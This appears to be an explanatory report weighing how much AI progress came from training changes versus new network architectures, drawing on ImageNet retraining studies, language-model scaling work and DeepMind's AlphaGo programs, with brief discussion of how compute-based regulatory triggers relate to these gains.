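# How much of AI's capability gains came from training changes and how much from new architectures

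## What counts as a training change and what as a new architecture

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. Most current AI systems are neural networks, including image classifiers, game-playing programs and chatbots. Developers improve them by changing the design of the network, or by keeping the design and changing how they train it. How much progress came from each matters to regulators, because a rule that requires developers to test a model may be triggered by one kind of change but not the other.

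### Design and training

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Neurons form layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image model might come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces.

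A network's architecture is its types of layer and the connections between them, apart from the values that the network learns. Most leading language models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 whose central operation, attention, picks out the parts of the input that matter most. One architecture can come in many sizes. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained four transformers with between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters (the weights and other learned values). All four have 32 layers of the same kinds, but the bigger ones have wider layers with more attention units in each. They therefore share an architecture, and their extra size counts as compute, which belongs with training changes.

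Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The training program feeds the network an example and measures the error with a score called the loss. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. The rule for this step is called the optimiser. The simplest is w ← w − ηg, where w is the weight, g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is the step size, or learning rate.

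For a language model, the example is a stretch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/8, the loss on that token is ln 8, about 2.1, and if it gave a probability of 1/4, the loss is ln 4, about 1.4. The pretraining loss is the average loss over text held out of training. Researchers also report it as log-perplexity, since perplexity is e raised to the loss (8 and 4 for the two losses above).

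A training change alters how developers train a network without changing the network's design. Examples include more compute, better data, a different objective or optimiser, self-play (in which a system trains on games against itself), and further training after the first stage. The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For transformers, a common approximation of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

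### From pretraining to use

The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the final ones, so they show the stages of training a modern language model in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, in which the model learned to predict text from up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model then trained on another 100 billion tokens, concentrated on code, mathematics and general knowledge. A third stage, which used 100 billion tokens for the larger model, trained it on long documents and extended the amount of text it can handle at once to about 65,000 tokens. A model at this point, before any post-training, is called a base model.

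Post-training covers everything after that. The Olmo team fine-tuned the base model first on worked examples and then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Many of the rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was right. For the larger model, the base-model stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. A model's lineage is the record of which models it descends from. Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, both descend from Olmo 3 Base.

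Developers can make training changes at each of these stages. They can vary the compute, text and optimiser in pretraining, the examples in fine-tuning, and the tasks and rewards in RL. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can supply data at any stage. Developers mostly introduce new architectures before pretraining, because pretraining fits the weights to a particular design.

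A third source of improvement is inference compute, the computation used when a finished model runs, including for long reasoning before an answer. Using more of it changes neither the architecture nor the weights. In practice its effect is hard to separate from that of training, because developers use RL to teach models to reason at length, and the benefit appears only when the model has the compute to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of the earlier progress to larger models, more data and more compute in the first stage of training, and finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute.

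### Compute-equivalent gain

A better image classifier and a better reasoning method have no natural unit in common. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as the currency. Their procedure is to train a model with compute C and the new method, record its performance, and estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the same performance. The compute-equivalent gain is

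gain = C′ / C

If method B reaches the same performance with 10^20 FLOP that method A reaches with 3 × 10^20 FLOP, B's gain over A is a factor of 3. Both methods should use their compute as well as possible, because otherwise the ratio reflects bad settings.

Most of the post-training techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved results on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Prompting a model to think step by step improved results on many benchmarks by more than a ninefold increase would have, with no extra training but roughly ten times the inference compute. These are rough estimates, often lower bounds, based on other groups' published results.

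"Effective compute" is the gain multiplied by the compute actually spent. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown explained it by imagining a researcher who scales up a 2012 model until it matches a 2018 one, using more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

A single number can describe the gain only if the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute. The part of the loss above a floor set by the unpredictability of the text is roughly proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute and the exponent a depends on the method. If the old method has exponent a and the new one has exponent b, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old method's compute. The gain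 is therefore constant if the two exponents are equal and changes with scale otherwise.

If a is 0.06 and b is 0.08, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, so every ten-thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by ten. A method whose gain is 3 when the old method uses 3 × 10^20 FLOP will have a gain of 30 when the old method uses 3 × 10^24, meaning it would need only 10^23 for the same result. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a constant gain shifts the line sideways, while one that grows with compute makes it steeper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes a pure shift in its main estimates because it lacked frontier models at sufficiently different scales to test the alternative. But Gundlach and colleagues found a change of slope in one case, the move from an older recurrent design to the transformer, where the gain was 7.9 at one level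 of loss and 29 at a lower one.

### Dividing the credit

Gains multiply, so a change's percentage share of the total can depend on the order in which the changes are counted. Suppose two independent changes multiply effective compute by 4 and by 16, for a total gain of 64. If the fourfold change comes first, it raises effective compute from 1 to 4 and gets 3 of the 63 added units, about 5%. If it comes second, it raises effective compute from 16 to 64 and gets 48 of the 63, about 76%. Logarithms remove this dependence on order by turning the product into a sum. A gain of 4 is two doublings and a gain of 16 is four, so the shares are one third and two thirds.

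Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better pretraining methods contributed a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. The methods account for 2% of the total if the two factors are added, but about 42% on a logarithmic scale. A factor with a small log share can still save a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues split a total gain of about 3,400 into factors of 352, 3.7 and 2.6, with log shares of 72%, 16% and 12%. A developer who gave up the last of these would need 2.6 times the compute.

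When the outcome is a score or a loss rather than a product of separate factors, researchers often use Shapley values, a method from game theory. They add the factors in every possible order and average what each one contributes. Erdil and Besiroglu used this method in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) to split credit among compute, data and algorithms, because their model of performance was nonlinear and they could not read its coefficients directly as shares.

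This division assumes that the separate gains have been measured correctly. Researchers usually measure them with ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to see what it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four later refinements of the transformer one at a time, and the separate gains multiplied to 3.55. When they reverted all four together, the gain was only 1.33. That combined estimate is imprecise, since it rose to 2.7 when they used individual training curves instead of curves fitted across several model sizes. They attribute the gap between the separate and combined gains to parts of a design suiting each other, so that putting one old part into a modern network hurts performance more than the part did in its original network. Patel and Han found a weaker interaction in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained combinations of seven model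 recipes and seven text collections, and adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Testing at small scale causes a different kind of error. Most ablations use small models because large ones cost too much, and a design whose advantage grows with compute may look ordinary in a small test. Ho and colleagues note that older architectures can be more efficient at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) also cites a researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and described many ideas that look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones.

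The choice of baseline can determine the answer. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers with one added refinement, which they assumed gave a constant twofold gain. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against the older recurrent design, but does not grow when measured against ordinary transformers. A badly tuned baseline also makes whatever is compared with it look better. Wen and colleagues sped up a widely copied training recipe for a 100-million-parameter model by as much as a factor of 2 just by correcting its learning rate.

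The measured gain also depends on the metric. Loss is precise, but Patel and Han could not use it to compare models trained on different text, so they used a set of ten benchmarks, which gave noisier results. A gain on one task may not carry over to another. In the table that Davidson and colleagues compiled, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 on following instructions and no gain on many other language tasks. A capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) smooths out such differences by combining many benchmarks into a single score, but the score depends on which benchmarks are included.

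Distillation also complicates the accounting. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of BERT, a larger model, with about 3% of the training compute. The saving looks so large partly because the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

The published categories do not match the distinction between training and architecture either, so no figure for algorithms in this literature measures architecture alone. "Algorithmic progress" in Ho and colleagues includes new architectures, new optimisers and better data, and their method cannot separate them. The "model" side in Patel and Han includes learning-rate schedules.

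### Borderline cases

Switching optimisers is a training change, because the finished network has the same layers and connections whichever optimiser set its weights. The size of the gain is less clear. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW, the long-standing default, with newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP, and found that the advantage of the newer ones shrank from a factor of 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a steady gain of about 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the settings correctly for each size, but the gain vanished when they did not.

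Small errors matter here because loss changes slowly with compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in estimated compute (0.02 / 0.05). *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also supports a roughly constant advantage, with AdamW needing 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon across most training lengths. The decline that Wen and colleagues saw was probably at least partly due to settings, but this evidence doesn't establish what happens at frontier scale.

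The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens before the network processes it, also counts as a training change because it is part of preparing the data, although it affects the size of the network's first and last layers. Changing the tokeniser also changes the unit in which loss is measured, so losses per token are not directly comparable between tokenisers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that a poor tokeniser can raise training cost by 68%, but they leave tokenisers out of their totals because the evidence is too uncertain.

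Either a training change or a new architecture can increase context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Olmo 3 gained its long context from an added stage of training. A new form of attention that reduces the computation needed for long inputs would be a change of architecture.

A mixture of experts is a network that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. It is a new architecture because it replaces a standard layer with several alternative ones and a mechanism for choosing among them. Gundlach and colleagues treated its gain as a constant factor of 2, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies that found much larger gains, which rose with compute.

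The balance between model size and data is the easiest case to misclassify. With a fixed compute budget C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, favoured larger models, while Chinchilla scaling, which succeeded it in 2022, shifted the balance towards data. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues give about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under the old rule, and about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the new one. The new split has a gain of 3.7 at that budget and more at larger ones. The network is nearly nine times smaller but has the same design, so this is a training change. A gain can therefore depend on scale without any change in architecture.

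### Triggers

A trigger is the measurable condition that starts a duty to test, report or review. It may be an amount of training compute, as in several existing laws, a change in a model's lineage, or a level of pretraining loss. Which of these triggers is met depends on the kind of change that caused a jump in capability. Suppose a review is required at 10^26 FLOP. A developer whose new architecture or better optimiser makes training three times as compute-efficient could use 4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the capability that previously took 1.2 × 10^26, and so stay below the threshold. Reinforcement learning on an existing base model may add little to the compute count and does not change the base model's pretraining loss, though a rule about modified models could still apply. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer for this reason, with protective measures starting at a capability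 level below the one considered dangerous to leave room for inexpensive improvements made after the test.

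## Image recognition: old networks retrained with new methods

Image recognition offers some of the clearest evidence on how much progress came from training and how much from architecture, because researchers have retrained old networks with later methods. Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's highest-ranked label is correct, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among its five highest-ranked.

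### AlexNet

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, was a convolutional network, a type of design that dates from the 1980s. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Once it learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it can therefore detect that pattern anywhere, and it needs far fewer weights than a layer that connects every pixel to every neuron. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such a network to read handwritten digits, and by 1998 convolutional networks were in commercial use. AlexNet kept the same basic plan, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones.

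The 1989 network had about 10,000 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, while AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million colour photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reports that AlexNet took five to six days to train on two graphics processors, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. The chips' memory and the training time were the main limits on the network's size.

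A network this large can memorise its training images instead of learning general patterns, which is called overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two training methods to reduce it. The first, data augmentation, trains the network on altered copies of each image. They randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured the images, and the recolouring alone cut top-1 error by more than 1 percentage point. The second, dropout, switches off each neuron in certain layers with probability 0.5 at every training step, so no neuron can depend on any particular other neuron.

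AlexNet also changed the design of the network. Its neurons used the function max(0, x) instead of an S-shaped curve, and a small test network reached the same training error six times faster with this function. A change to how the network normalises the outputs of neighbouring neurons cut top-5 error by 1.2 points, and a change to how it summarises them cut it by 0.3 points. A variant of AlexNet won the competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The normalising and summarising changes explain little of that margin, but the study included no older convolutional network trained on the same data and hardware, so the result cannot be divided between design and training.

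In 2022, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and cut its test error from 4.1% to 1.6% with a modern loss, optimiser, data augmentation and dropout, along with the max(0, x) function. He used the same training images, but training took nearly four times as long. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* cites the experiment as evidence that better algorithms contributed to the success of modern image recognition.

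### Residual connections

After AlexNet, researchers made networks more accurate by adding layers, but beyond a certain depth extra layers made them less accurate. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-1 error of 27.94% for a plain network with 18 layers and 28.54% for one with 34. The deeper network also made more errors on its own training images, so overfitting was not the cause. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra ones pass their input through unchanged. Training did not find this solution, even with three times as many steps.

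Their remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input of a small block of layers to the block's output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input, F(x) is what the layers in the block compute, and y goes to the next block. If a block does best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce x through several layers. Otherwise the block learns a correction to its input. He and colleagues measured smaller layer outputs in residual networks than in plain ones, which fits this explanation.

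Residual connections cut the 34-layer network's error from 28.54% to 25.03%. Both versions had the same number of parameters, the same training and almost exactly the same compute, so the 3.5-point gain came from the architecture. The gain was only 0.06 points at 18 layers, so testing only small networks would not have revealed it.

Residual networks, or ResNets, could then be made much deeper. A combination of six of them, with up to 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%. Other designs and training methods had already brought the error down from AlexNet's 15.3% to below 7%, so residual connections account for only part of the fall. Residual networks could also still overfit. On a smaller set of images, one with 1,202 layers learned its training data almost perfectly but made more test errors than one with 110 layers (7.93% against 6.43%).

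### The same networks with newer training

ResNets became the standard baseline for new designs, often trained with their original methods. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) updated the training of a 200-layer ResNet and raised its top-1 accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%. Two small design changes, already in common use, then raised it to 83.4%. Training accounted for 3.2 points of the 4.4-point gain, or about three quarters.

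The researchers added the changes one at a time, and some helped only in combination. Lengthening training from 90 to 350 passes over the data at first lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network overfitted, and it became useful only with methods that discourage memorisation. Dropout lowered accuracy by another 0.3 points until they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. That reduction added 1.5 points, the largest gain of any step. The three-quarters share might therefore have differed if the design changes had come first.

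With the two design changes and a better choice of depth, width and image size, ResNets also reached accuracy similar to that of EfficientNet, a newer architecture, while running 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's AI chips. Google researchers had developed EfficientNet in 2019 with the help of an automated search over designs. Its training methods were close to those Bello and colleagues used.

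*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the architecture of the 50-layer network ResNet-50 unchanged and looked for the best way to train it. The network's accuracy was 75.3% with the original training recipe and 76.1% with the one supplied by PyTorch, a software library. The best new recipe raised it to 80.4%, using a different optimiser and loss, stronger data augmentation and 600 passes over the data instead of 90. Across 100 runs of a 300-pass version with different random starting points, the standard deviation was 0.1 points, so chance cannot explain the improvement.

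The gain did not require more compute. A shorter recipe reached 78.1% accuracy with 100 passes over images of 160 by 160 pixels, 2 points higher than the PyTorch recipe, which used 90 passes at 224 by 224. A convolutional network's compute per image is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so the shorter recipe used a little over half as much training compute.

The best recipe did not help every network. It raised the accuracy of a 152-layer ResNet from 78.3% to 82.0%, but left the smallest EfficientNet almost unchanged (77.1% before, 77.0% after) and lowered a vision transformer from 81.8% to 80.4%. Wightman and colleagues had tuned the recipe for ResNet-50 and did not adjust it for the others.

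### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, applied the transformer from language modelling to images. It cuts an image into square patches and treats them much like the words of a sentence, so attention can relate any patch to any other. Vision transformers soon overtook convolutional networks on ImageNet. They were trained with new methods as well as having a new architecture, but many researchers credited attention for the improvement.

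Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of training and architecture separately in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. They started with a ResNet-50 that had 76.1% accuracy and compared it with Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size that scored 81.3%. Training the ResNet with methods similar to those used for vision transformers raised its accuracy to 78.8%, which closed just over half of the gap. They then kept the training fixed and changed the design step by step, borrowing features from transformers but not attention. Enlarging the convolution filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 added 0.7 points, and removing most of the activation functions (the functions that neurons apply to their sums) added another 0.7. The finished network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0% with about the same compute per image as Swin-T.

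Training changes accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained, and design changes, none of which added attention, accounted for the other 3.2. The design share may be somewhat too high, since Wightman and colleagues got 79.8% from an unchanged ResNet-50 with the same number of passes over the data. However, ConvNeXt might also have improved with a recipe tuned for it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether transformers pull ahead with more data, as some researchers expected because their design builds in fewer assumptions about images. After pretraining on about 14 million images, a large ConvNeXt scored 87.5% and the corresponding Swin transformer scored 87.3%. Liu and colleagues also built versions of ConvNeXt that kept the same image resolution throughout the network, as the original vision transformer does. At three sizes, these scored within 0.2 points of vision transformers trained with improved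 methods.

*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison with much more data and compute. The researchers pretrained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The largest reached 90.3% accuracy after about 110,000 core-hours of pretraining on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and 90.4% with a change to the fine-tuning. The best NFNet trained on ImageNet alone had reached 86.8%. The researchers estimated that a vision transformer with a reported accuracy of 90.2% would have needed 120,000 core-hours on the same chips, and that a larger one, which had reached 90.45%, would have needed 280,000.

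The comparison matched approximate compute budgets but not training recipes. The transformer results came from other teams, who had pretrained on a slightly smaller collection of images, and Smith and colleagues had optimised their networks for the TPU-v4. Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and trains stably. Architectural advances can still matter by helping a model meet that condition, as the residual connection did for the 34-layer network of 2015, which was hard to train without it. Among designs that meet the condition, the choice between convolution and attention made little difference to accuracy on ImageNet.

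### Estimates for the whole field

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute successive networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The amount fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. EfficientNet, the most efficient network in the comparison, needed 22 times fewer passes over the data than AlexNet and half as much compute per pass.

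Hernandez and Brown trained most of the networks with nearly the same recipe, so the 44-fold efficiency gain mainly reflects differences between the networks. But they gave every network except AlexNet a smoother schedule for reducing the learning rate, a training change that often improved measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Part of the gain also came from choosing a suitable size. Shrinking a ResNet-50 to suit the easier target of AlexNet's accuracy made it 2.1 times as efficient with the same kinds of layer. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown ran only some ablations and did not divide the total gain among its causes.

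In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to the published accuracy, compute, data and year of more than a hundred models. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to algorithms and the rest to compute. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large vision transformer, the shares were 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data.

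They also criticised the use of a fixed accuracy target, because an easy target makes algorithmic progress look slow. In their own model, the halving time was 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy but only 0.7 months for 88%. Their approach does not separate new architectures from new training methods, however, because it represents algorithmic progress by the year of publication. They also excluded new implementations of older models, partly because they considered the reported results unreliable. Their data therefore leave out old networks with new training, which could separate the two.

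### New designs with new training

Bello and colleagues observed that researchers often publish a new architecture together with less prominent changes to training, and compare it with an older network trained by outdated methods. The new design then gets credit for both changes. For example, the developers of ResNet-D, a modified ResNet from 2018, reported 79.2% accuracy for the 50-layer version, about 3 points above their baseline, but they had also changed the training. When Wightman and colleagues trained both designs with their own best recipe, ResNet-D scored 80.7% and the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 80.4%, which reduced the advantage to 0.3 points.

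Comparing two networks on the same recipe can still be unfair. Wightman and colleagues developed separate recipes for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, with the same number of passes over the data. ResNet-50 was more accurate with its own recipe, by 79.9% to 79.6%, and DeiT-S was more accurate with the other, by 80.4% to 79.2%. Researchers who tried only one recipe could have drawn a confident conclusion about which architecture was better, but that conclusion would have depended on the recipe they chose. With each network on its own recipe, the transformer led by 0.5 percentage points, but this comparison also depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for each recipe.

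## Go: self-play and network design in AlphaGo and its successors

A program that plays a board game can create its own training data by playing against itself, whereas an image classifier learns from photographs that people collected and labelled. Between 2015 and 2018, the AI company DeepMind combined self-play with new network designs and took computer Go from amateur level to well beyond the best human players. Its researchers also measured the effects of some of these changes separately.

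In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation.

### AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two neural networks that make the search manageable. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move, which lets the search concentrate on promising ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop before the end of the game.

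For AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a 13-layer convolutional policy network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It chose the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then had a copy of this network play against its own earlier versions, and used reinforcement learning to make the moves from won games more likely. After a day of this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, though both had the same architecture.

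The value network was trained last. Training it on complete human games led to overfitting, because consecutive positions differ by only one stone but share a result. The researchers therefore generated 30 million games by self-play and took one position from each, which nearly eliminated the overfitting.

To choose a move, AlphaGo ran many simulations, each of which followed a path through a tree of possible continuations. At every position on the path it took the move with the highest value of

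Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus u is larger for moves with a high P, but it shrinks as N grows. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast game played to the end with a much simpler policy. It then updated Q for every move on the path. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

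Researchers compare such programs by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference d between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of about 76%, and a lead of 600 to about 97%. Single-machine AlphaGo was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,077 without the policy network. The policy network playing without search was rated 1,517.

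Self-play contributed to AlphaGo mainly through the value network. The policy network trained by self-play played better on its own, but the one trained only on human games worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves. A version of AlphaGo running on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and an improved version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016.

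### Learning from self-play alone

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used neither human games nor rollouts. It had a single network that output a set of move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. The network's input was only the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was, whereas AlphaGo had also received hand-designed features.

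The network started with random weights and improved by repeating a cycle:

1. At each turn of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations guided by the current network. The share of simulations that went through each move gave a new set of move probabilities, π.
2. The program chose its move according to π and continued to the end of the game, where the rules determined the winner, z (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss).
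3. Training adjusted the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
4. The updated network guided the search in later games.

The cycle works because π is usually better than p. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that initially favours a move that wins a pawn. The search finds that the opponent then has a dangerous reply, so it lowers the move's evaluation and spends more simulations on a safer move. Training then makes the network more likely to suggest the safer move immediately, so the next search starts from a better guess and can find further improvements.

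The loss that AlphaGo Zero minimised was

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term measures the error in predicting the winner, and the second measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but the search devotes 60% of its simulations to it, training pushes the 10% up towards 60%. A new version of the network took over the generation of games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best version so far.

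After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. It played on a single machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

### The contribution of network design

AlphaGo Zero's network differed from AlphaGo Lee's in two main ways. It had residual connections, which DeepMind took from image recognition, and it combined the policy and value networks into one. Silver and colleagues tested both changes by training four versions, one for each combination of layer type (convolutional or residual) and network layout (separate or combined). All four learned from the same 2 million self-play games and then played using AlphaGo Zero's search, at 5 seconds per move.

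Residual layers raised the rating by more than 600 points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. Together, the two changes were worth about 1,200 points, which corresponds to winning 99.9% of games against the old design.

The new types of layer and connection don't account for all of this gain. The residual networks had 20 blocks of two layers each, while the convolutional ones had only 12 layers, so the first 600 points include the effect of a larger network. The effects of size and residual connections are hard to separate, because He and colleagues had found that image networks without residual connections could become less accurate with more layers. The second 600 points partly reflect speed, since evaluating one network takes less time than evaluating two and leaves more time for search. But the researchers thought it mattered more that learning to predict both moves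 and winners gave the network a more general representation of the board. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners.

The test also helped the older designs by training them on games that the finished AlphaGo Zero had generated. In a real training run, each network must produce its own games, and a weaker network produces weaker games, so the older designs might have ended up even further behind. On the other hand, AlphaGo Zero might have made up for a weaker design with longer training. The 1,200 points measure how much the design matters when the training data are fixed, but they are weak evidence of how much self-play matters.

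### The contribution of self-play

To test self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same 20-block architecture on human games. This network predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-play network (54.3% against 49.0%) and was stronger at the start, but the self-play network beat it within 24 hours of training.

The two training methods, however, used very different amounts of compute. The human games came from an existing archive, while self-play required 1,600 simulations for every move of 4.9 million games, or roughly a trillion simulations at 150 moves per game. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well self-play would have done with the same amount of compute as training on human games.

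AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used the same architecture, reinforcement learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games, and it kept the hand-designed features and rollouts of AlphaGo Lee. It won 60–0 against top professionals in online games in January 2017. The version of AlphaGo Zero compared below had a larger network, with 40 blocks, and trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

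| Program | Start of training | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Human games | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over Master implies a win rate of 87%, and it won 89 of 100 games in a match with longer thinking times. Master, which began with human games, was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, so it already had more than three quarters of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero. Human data therefore did not limit a program to human level if enough self-play followed. The human games were also unnecessary, since AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and became somewhat stronger than Master.

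The 1,119 points cannot be divided further between the new network and the new training cycle, because Master had both. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) acknowledged that the single network helped but gave most of the credit to "the algorithmic change". The 1,200-point effect of the redesign suggests that the network deserves more credit than they gave it. The program would have been much weaker without the redesign, even with excellent training data, but it needed self-play to generate those data.

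### Search during play

AlphaGo Zero's rating also depended on inference compute. Without search, when its network played the move with the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, which is 2,130 points lower than with search. The formula predicts that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Even so, the network alone was within 100 points of AlphaGo Fan, which used search on 176 GPUs. Self-play training had transferred much of the benefit of search into the network's weights.

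Longer searches brought diminishing returns in the chess system that Braun trained in 2026. Its network has 6.3 million parameters and trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs. The system's rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000, so the first 100 simulations added slightly more points than the next 99,900.

Developers can also reach the same strength by training longer and searching less. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, in which ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute and extra search could replace some of that compute at a predictable rate. The rating of a program that uses search therefore depends on its architecture, training and inference compute.

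### AlphaZero and KataGo

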